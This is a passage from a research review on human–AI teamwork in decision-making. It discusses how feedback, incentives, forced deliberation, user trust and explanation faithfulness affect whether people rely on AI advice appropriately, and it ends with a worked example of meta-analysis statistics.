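On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. People did much better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the benefit may be smaller because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies with this result. They found no such signs for synergy, which compares the combination with the better of the two alone, and removing any one paper hardly changed the average synergy. The results varied enormously, and chance in sampling accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in synergy.

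Results differed most clearly between tasks where people were better than the AI and tasks where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

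Part of the contrast may have a simpler cause, which is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Someone who ignores the AI performs as well as she would alone. If she is better than the AI, she therefore needs no special skill to avoid a loss, although ignoring it produces no synergy. If the AI is better, ignoring it produces a loss, and she has to give up much of her own judgement to avoid one.

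The type of task also made a significant difference, with losses for decisions and an uncertain gain for creating content. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can supply the ideas for a picture or text while the AI fills in routine details. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from content creation tasks. The analysis also looked at each factor separately, so the difference could partly reflect whether people or the AI were better at these tasks.

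Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly affected synergy, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. Their evidence doesn't justify this suggestion for explanations, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used different tasks or more accurate AI.

An average across all the studies could also hide opposite effects. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more closely should bring the team's performance nearer to the AI's when the AI is better, but may lead people away from their own correct answers when they are better. Vaccaro and colleagues expect explanations to interact with other factors, but had too few studies to detect this. Feedback may be one such factor. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning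 is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that explanations were associated with higher synergy when participants also learned the correct answers.

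## Feedback, incentives and effort

A good explanation can fail if people don't know how to use it or don't make the effort. Outcome feedback (telling people the correct answer after each case) gives them information about when to trust the AI. Payment, time limits and enforced delays mainly change how much effort they make.

### Why an explanation may need feedback

Suppose a loan model is usually right when its explanation ranks card debt first, but usually wrong when it ranks time in the job first. A loan officer who finds out which borrowers repaid could notice this after a few dozen cases and start checking the explanations that rank time in the job first. Without those outcomes, she can't connect the explanations with the model's mistakes. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, helps only users who can learn that highlighted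 punctuation signals an error.

People need feedback less when they can check the answer themselves, as with a path drawn through a maze. Many real decisions allow neither prompt feedback nor such a check. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### The re-analysis of 74 studies

Berger and colleagues recoded the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis to see how much opportunity participants had to learn. The typical study had one session and no practice trials, and the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

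The table shows human-AI synergy with and without feedback and explanations.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Neither | 124 | −0.14 | −0.40 to 0.10 |
| Feedback without explanations | 74 | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.28 |

Berger and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, to measure the strength of this evidence. Among conditions with explanations, the Bayes factor was 21, meaning the data were 21 times as likely if feedback is related to synergy as if it is not. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 95% sure of a relationship. Among conditions without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is slight evidence against a relationship.

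The evidence that explanations and feedback together produce positive synergy is weaker. The Bayes factor for any synergy, positive or negative, was 4, and the interval included zero.

None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so an apparent effect of feedback may be due to some other difference between the studies. The 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as people, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without explanations.

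Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the factors from the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the results never changed. This check is reassuring, but it can't rule out the influence of factors that the meta-analysis did not record or of several factors acting together. The benefit of feedback could also be larger than it appears, because most studies averaged performance over all cases, including those before participants had learned anything.

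### Experiments that assigned feedback at random

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 1,511 people in total, that varied both feedback and explanations. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Some also saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model, either overall or for that couple. Half the groups learned the real outcome after each final prediction.

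The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (AI's prediction − initial prediction)

If someone starts at 40% and the AI predicts 70%, a final prediction of 55% gives a weight of 0.5. A final prediction of 85% overshoots the AI's prediction and gives a weight of 1.5.

Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced prediction errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a non-significant 0.05 in the second. Explanations had no reliable effect on either outcome, and feedback did not make them significantly more useful. All groups saw the same AI predictions, so this result counts against the pattern Berger and colleagues found.

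The gain in accuracy was small partly because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of predictions that overshot the AI's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People also gave the AI less weight after a case in which following it had made their prediction worse, although the AI was more accurate than they were on average. Second dates depend on many factors that the data don't include, so one bad outcome is weak evidence of whether the AI's advice was sensible.

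Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a similar test with advice from a language model. In their third experiment, 420 students reconsidered their answers to five reasoning questions. The AI argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident about. Some students discussed each question with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint naming its answer. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

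| Form of advice | Feedback | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, they followed an AI with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback the AI's record made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which gave people AI recommendations without feedback, also found no overall learning over time.

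However, the students learned from feedback how often the AI was right, not when it was right. When the AI had already been right four times, students who got feedback were more likely to give up their correct answer than students who didn't (67% compared with 38%). It was reasonable to trust an AI with a perfect record, but that trust didn't help students recognise its first mistake.

The effect of feedback was larger for conversations than for hints, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). Both experiments show that feedback changes how much people follow an AI, but neither confirms that feedback makes explanations more useful. Both experiments were short, with ten scored cases in one and five in the other, and learning which explanations accompany mistakes probably takes longer than learning whether an AI is generally reliable.

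More feedback may not always help. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) considers cases where repeated corrections fail to change what people say they believe about an AI, and suggests testing other formats, such as a running summary of the AI's performance.

### Payment and time pressure

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of payment on 114 people solving hard mazes. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer from the AI were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate.

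This fits their view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In the earlier maze example, checking with written directions took 114 seconds, while accepting every answer lost only 60. If higher pay doubles the value of a right answer, accepting every answer loses 120 seconds, so checking becomes worthwhile.

Higher pay could therefore make a cumbersome explanation useful, but only if the explanation contains something people can use to check the answer. The payment study did not test this, because it compared the AI's answer alone with a path highlighted on the maze and left out written directions. Its published comparisons also don't show whether the highlighted path helped more at one pay rate than at the other.

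Differences in pay could explain some conflicts between studies, but many papers don't report how participants were paid. Of the 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues coded, 141 came from conditions that paid for performance and 88 from conditions that didn't. They found no information about incentives for the remaining 141.

Time pressure makes careful checking harder. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens, a task based on one by Lage and colleagues. Participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation either at the start or after making an initial decision. Under time pressure, people were faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start, but they accepted more of its wrong answers. Neither difference appeared among people without time pressure.

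An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once people had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same after the timer disappeared. Studies that switch the same people between conditions could therefore miss an effect of time pressure. Every recommendation in both experiments came with an explanation, so the experiments show how time pressure changes the effect of an explanation's timing, but not whether explanations help.

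### Making people think first

Designers can also force people to think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and picked a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate content and flavour. Some people saw this advice immediately. Others had to either make their own decision first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

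| Outcome | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced deliberation reduced overreliance, but people still caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes than they would have avoided on their own. It also hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging by the figures, accuracy when the AI was right was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forced deliberation, so the extra effort probably led people to miss some good advice. At those rates, forced deliberation would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time.

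The three forced designs did not differ significantly from one another. Waiting 30 seconds gives people no new information, so any benefit must come from the extra thought. Deciding first gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's. All three designs included explanations, so the experiment can't show whether forced deliberation made the explanations more useful or would have worked just as well without them.

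Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether the benefit of forced deliberation varied with *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forced deliberation raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. They conclude that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups.

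The evidence for this is modest, because the difference between the two gains is about 1.5 standard errors. The gains in choosing the ingredient to remove were similar, at 21 points for people with a high need for cognition and 17 for the others.

### The user's current trust

People who distrust an AI reject many of its right answers, so an explanation that makes them agree more often is likely to help. The same explanation may harm people who already accept too many of the AI's answers. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found both problems among doctors diagnosing simulated patients. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at higher levels.

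The researchers then tested explanations that appeared only when trust was low. Doctors made diagnoses and lay people answered science questions. Everyone worked through 30 cases, learned the correct answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group never saw explanations, another always did, and a third saw them only after giving a rating of 4 or lower. Each group had 20 doctors or 30 lay people.

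At moments of low trust, these selective explanations reduced the rejection of right answers by 13–31% and increased accuracy by 10–19%, compared with no explanations. Constant explanations helped less and made the doctors less accurate. A study that only compared constant explanations with none could conclude that explanations are useless or harmful, even if they help at the right moments.

These estimates call for some caution because they cover only moments of low trust. Explanations can change people's later trust, so the low-trust moments may differ between groups in the kinds of people or cases involved, even though the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

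The explanations gave people information, but they may also have increased effort, because people had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision. In a separate test, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help distrustful users, so a delay alone may not be enough. However, that delay came before the advice, when users had nothing to consider yet.

For users with high trust, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance without adding any information. Giving them reasons why the AI might be wrong also reduced it, by 10–23%.

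A system can adapt to a user's trust only if it can estimate that trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason estimated trust from people's interactions with the AI, their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. A bank that wanted a model to adapt to its loan officers' trust would probably have to keep asking them how much they trusted it.

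## Whether ratings, prediction tests, decisions and faithfulness scores agree

Studies of the same explanation can also conflict because they measure different outcomes. Most outcomes belong to one of four families:

| Outcome | What researchers measure | Example with a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How much people say they trust, like or understand the AI | She gives the model 4 out of 5 for trust |
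| Prediction | How well people predict the model's output | She says whether the model will refuse the next applicant |
| Decisions | How often people decide correctly with the AI's help | She approves applicants who go on to repay |
| Computed faithfulness | How well the explanation matches the model's behaviour, scored without people | The model's score falls when a tester removes the features the explanation names |

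Many studies report only one of these, and readers may take a gain on it as a sign of gains on the others.

### Confidence and accuracy in predicting a model

Prediction tests measure *simulatability*, or how well a person can predict a model's output. In one type of test, people see the model's answer to a question and then predict its answer to a changed version of that question. The benefit of an explanation is people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

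Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. A volunteer might learn how GPT-4 answered "Do all birds fly?" and then predict its answer to "Do some birds fly?" Volunteers first predicted without an explanation, then saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table shows accuracy by type of follow-up question.

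| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers 100 predictions, so the largest gain is only six more correct answers. Volunteers also saw every question twice, and the second look may have raised their confidence and accuracy whether or not the explanation helped. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, volunteers did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, even with the explanation.

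The volunteers' written reasons suggest why the type of question matters. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, or when the question was so similar to the original that people could expect the same answer. Some explanations also distracted people with persuasive details that were irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

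A study that collects only ratings, such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, cannot detect this gap between confidence and accuracy. In that study, adding text to charts raised trust, and a statistical analysis attributed most of the increase to higher perceived understanding, but participants may only have felt that they understood the model better. The text about one chart also mentioned that similar heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could make people trust the model without teaching them how it works.

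### When people make their own decisions

Predicting a model's output is often a *proxy task*, a simplified task that stands in for the decisions people will make with the AI's help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to those decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgements with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

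In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| Task and outcome | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meal: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
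| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when its explanations showed similar meals, while people who made their own judgments about the meals trusted it more when the explanations listed ingredients. Yet showing similar meals was significantly better at helping the second group catch the AI's mistakes. A designer who relied on the prediction test would have expected no difference in performance between the two explanations, and one who relied on trust ratings from the real task would have chosen the explanation that helped people catch fewer mistakes.

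Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference, because people who have to predict an AI's output must study its explanations, and they prefer the ones that take less thought. When people make their own decisions, they can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. In a study that fits this account, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction test.

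Some results did agree. The two kinds of explanation led to the same accuracy in the prediction test, and overall accuracy on the real task didn't differ significantly (about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredients, judging by the figures in the table). Ratings also correctly indicated that giving explanations was better than giving none, but they didn't correctly indicate which of the two kinds was better, which is harder to determine. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 compared with 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%).

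The tasks also differed in more than their goal, since only people in the prediction test learned each meal's true fat content. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

Other studies have found similar conflicts. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of forecasts about business processes. Counterfactuals improved people's performance but were rated lower for satisfaction and simplicity. In the experiments on apartment prices, the visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, but people followed it no more closely than a hidden model with eight features.

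### Accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice

The share of correct decisions doesn't show whether people can tell correct advice from wrong advice. Researchers use *appropriate reliance* to mean accepting an AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found several ways of measuring this in 22 studies. Thirteen measured overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and eight measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

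These measures often use only the final decision, so, as in the tutoring experiment, they include mistakes that people would have made anyway. Two newer measures, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, also use the person's answer before she sees the advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / wrong first answers where the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / right first answers where the AI was wrong

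Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications before and after seeing a model's advice, and reconsiders only when she and the model disagree. The model is right on 80 applications, and her first answer is wrong on 20 of those. Her first answer is right on 10 of the other 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
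| Correct final decisions | 76 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

Explanations raise the participant's accuracy by 3 points, but they don't help her tell right advice from wrong. Without explanations, she switches to the model's answer 40% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. With them, those rates rise to 70% and 50%, so the gap is still 20 points. Her accuracy improves only because she is more willing to change her mind and the model is usually right.

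Without explanations, she ends up agreeing with 12 of the model's 20 mistakes, so a measure based on final decisions would count 12 cases of overreliance. But in 10 of those cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice.

The new measures require people to answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies used this procedure at least once. In the experiments on forced deliberation, making people decide first was one of the ways to reduce overreliance, so the procedure may itself change the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

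Studies may also divide by different totals. Palod and colleagues report the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time would score 20% on this measure, but 100% on the share of the AI's wrong answers that were accepted. A trust rating can't provide any of these quantities, since people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

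### Explanations of known faithfulness

The ideal test of whether faithfulness helps people would vary only faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 200 people and an invented task. Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether a simulated AI would put it in class A or class B. The class depended on one short stretch of the line, which had a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The rest had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look.

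A fully correct heatmap highlighted the stretch that determined the class. For other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
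| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The 70% and 55% groups did significantly worse than the fully correct group. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold, because accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. But the 70% group scored only about four points above the 50% expected from guessing, so a steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same result.

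In this experiment, more faithful explanations helped people predict the AI, but unevenly. Even with fully correct heatmaps, 28 of the 51 participants scored below 80%, and many did little better than guessing. Of the 23 who scored 80% or more, only 12 could state the rule correctly. Some of the others may have learned the pattern without being able to state it.

Ratings varied less with faithfulness than prediction accuracy did. In the group shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, where people were barely better than chance. Ratings had weak to moderate correlations with accuracy when the heatmap was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise. This is unsurprising at the two lowest levels, because there were few real differences in skill for ratings to reflect. The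 standard deviations in accuracy were 13.1 and 12.5 percentage points, and guessing on 20 questions would produce about 11. The near-zero correlations at 85% are more informative because people's scores varied more there.

Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a partly correct heatmap is worse than none. Experiments on decisions show that plainly false explanations can do harm. In one by Spitzer and colleagues, described by Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people worse at classifying architectural styles, both with the AI and alone afterwards.

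Yet explanations with no connection to the model can also help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Heatmaps from LIME, similar examples and words highlighted at random all improved people's accuracy. Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so their benefit must have come from something else, perhaps closer reading. If an experiment compares a new explanation only with no explanation, researchers could mistake such a benefit for evidence that the explanation is faithful.

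### Computed scores and human benefit

Researchers rarely know how faithful a real explanation is, so most studies use computed scores. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six feature attribution methods with 1,150 people and three image classifiers. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output on new images. The researchers hid the heatmaps during the test because a heatmap could give away the answer without teaching people anything about the model.

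The score is people's accuracy after training with heatmaps divided by their accuracy after training without them, combined across three sessions. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
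| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | **1.00** |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, which uses activity in one of the network's last layers, was the best method for huskies and wolves but the worst for ImageNet. The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and people can recognise snow as soon as a heatmap highlights it. The ImageNet set included many images that the model had misclassified. No method helped on that set, probably because a heatmap shows which part of an image the model used but not what it detected there.

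None of the faithfulness scores seemed to predict when a method would help. Measures of how complex a heatmap was, or how hard it was to see what it highlighted, predicted failures better. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) also found that computed scores did not represent what matters to people.

This doesn't show that faithfulness is useless to people. The scores may be poor measures of faithfulness, since they depend on the criterion and the replacement value. The comparison also has little statistical power, because with six methods on one dataset, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. The methods differ in readability as well as faithfulness, so a faithful but cluttered heatmap could be less useful than a simpler one. Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by setting the faithfulness themselves and keeping the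 heatmap's appearance the same, and they found a benefit from faithfulness.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied decisions instead of predictions. They asked 320 lay people whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the label and the model's confidence, and most also saw an explanation. The table shows how often people were right.

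| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people similar images gave the best results on ImageNet but significantly reduced accuracy on dog breeds, which most lay people cannot tell apart. A heatmap of the most noticeable object, made by a separate system that did not use the classifier, did about as well as Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's connection to the classifier gave people no clear advantage.

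The mix of images also affected the results. The researchers had chosen images so that the AI was wrong about two-thirds of them, and had altered some of those to fool it. When they left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the AI's confidence and 80.8% for the AI alone. On dog breeds, the AI alone did better than people who saw heatmaps or only its confidence.

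Nguyen and colleagues also found that three common computed scores correlated poorly with people's accuracy. But these scores measure whether a heatmap overlaps with a box people drew around the object, so they measure plausibility more than faithfulness. The result is a reason not to use such boxes to choose explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether faithful explanations help people.

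### When faithfulness should help

A more faithful explanation should be more useful if people can read it, their task depends on what the model does, and they can act on what they learn.

Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, since a simplified rule is easier to read but may mislead. Adding detail to make an explanation more faithful may therefore make it less useful.

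Whether people need to know about the model depends on the task. An auditor checking whether a bank's model uses postcodes needs a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one could hide the answer. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters much less to a loan officer who only has to decide whether one applicant will repay. The experiment with wavy lines couldn't separate these two uses because its AI was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task.

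People also need the knowledge to use the explanation and the authority to act on it. A loan officer who learns that a model relied on a postcode cannot help the applicant if she isn't allowed to overrule the model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, so faithfulness and prediction are partly linked by definition. This test is practical, but its result depends on the observer. A language model may use details in an explanation that a person would miss or misunderstand, so an explanation could pass the test without being much use to people.

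### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use algorithms or language models as stand-ins. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained an algorithm on the information that participants would see, including the explanation, and tested it on new cases. High accuracy means that this information is enough to do the task.

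One study compared the algorithm with people on three tasks. The results for people on the first task came from an earlier study, and the other two tasks had 20 people per explanation. The table shows a selection of the explanations. SHAP is a method based on Shapley values.

| Task | Explanation | Algorithm correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
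| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether increasing a feature raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm correctly identified which explanations would help people. It also reproduced the finding that LIME was better for judging a feature's effect and SHAP was better for detecting faulty data. But its accuracy was far higher than people's, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences in its scores may not correspond to differences in people's performance. On the faulty-data task, SHAP raised the algorithm's accuracy by almost 5 points, while people with SHAP scored 7 points lower than people with no explanation, though this difference was not significant.

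Simulating users with an algorithm is more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them. If a well-trained algorithm can't do the task with an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, although people could sometimes supply it from their own knowledge. People may still fail to understand an explanation that lets the algorithm succeed.

Language models can take prediction tests in place of people without special training. Hong and Roth gave two of them the same prediction task as their volunteers, with a larger set of questions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, language-model predictions (yes or no) matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random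 guessing. A researcher who used these models as stand-ins would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) argues that a simulation can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 59% with another, and a language model simulating them scores 90% and 87%. The model's scores are too high by 26 and 28 points, but the order is right because the two errors differ by less than the 5-point gap between the human scores. If the model scored 90% and 92%, the errors would differ by 7 points and the order would be wrong. The argument is sound, but researchers usually run a simulation because they don't know the gap between the human scores.

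Researchers tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five human studies. A rank correlation of 1 means a model put the explanations in the same order as people did, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Human outcome | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Stated interest in watching a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Accuracy after learning from explanations | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of decisions with AI advice | 0.67 |
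| Willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |
| Success at improving a model | 0.57 |

The overall average of 0.65 is encouraging but limited evidence of agreement, partly because the studies of learning, decisions and model improvement each compared only three conditions. A random order of three conditions has a one-in-six chance of matching the human order exactly and a one-in-two chance of correlating positively with it. The human order may also be uncertain. In the learning study, people's accuracy with the three kinds of explanation was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and the researchers calculated their confidence intervals as if this order were fixed.

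Success on one task didn't guarantee success on another. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for learning and decisions, but its correlation with the human order was −0.5 for improving a model. In a second decision dataset, based on short biographies, the language models were so accurate without explanations that explanations had little room to help. Kenny and colleagues left this dataset out of their main results.

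The closest match was for a rating, and ratings predict people's decisions poorly. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) accepts that language models' answers often resemble people's, but notes that different models can give substantially different answers to the same questions.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulations to supplement human studies, for example to choose which explanations to test with people. They found that 100 runs reproduced about 93% of the pairwise comparisons in a language model's full results, and 300 runs reproduced about 97%. More runs estimate the language model's ranking of the explanations more precisely, but they cannot correct a ranking that differs from people's.

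## What pooling the studies shows, and what it cannot show

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and measures how much those results vary. It can also check whether the results tend to differ with a study condition, such as the kind of explanation.

### How a meta-analysis works

Studies measure performance on different scales, so the analyst first converts each result into a standardised mean difference. Suppose that in each of three experiments, 50 loan officers receive a model's advice with an explanation and another 50 receive the advice alone. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a 6-point gap between the two groups' mean scores becomes a standardised difference of 0.6.

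| Study | Correct with explanation | Correct with advice alone | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 70% | 0.6 |
| B | 72% | 70% | 0.2 |
| C | 68% | 70% | −0.2 |

The average effect is 0.2. With 50 people per group, chance alone gives each estimate a variance of about 2/50 = 0.04. The statistic *Q* compares the actual spread of the results with this figure:

*Q* = sum of (effect − average)² / chance variance = (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 8

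If explanations had the same true effect in all three studies, *Q* would average 2, the number of studies minus one. A value of 8 or more would occur only about 2% of the time. *I²* turns the excess into a share:

*I²* = (*Q* − 2) / *Q* = (8 − 2) / 8 = 75%

So chance accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Analysts often call an *I²* of 25% low, 50% moderate and 75% high, as in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025). But *I²* doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. If the same three results came from groups of 200, *Q* would be 32 and *I²* 94%, because chance causes less variation between larger studies. The standard deviation of the true effects measures their spread more directly. The three results have a variance of 0.16, of which chance explains 0.04. The remaining 0.12 is the variance of the true effects, so their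 standard deviation is about 0.35.

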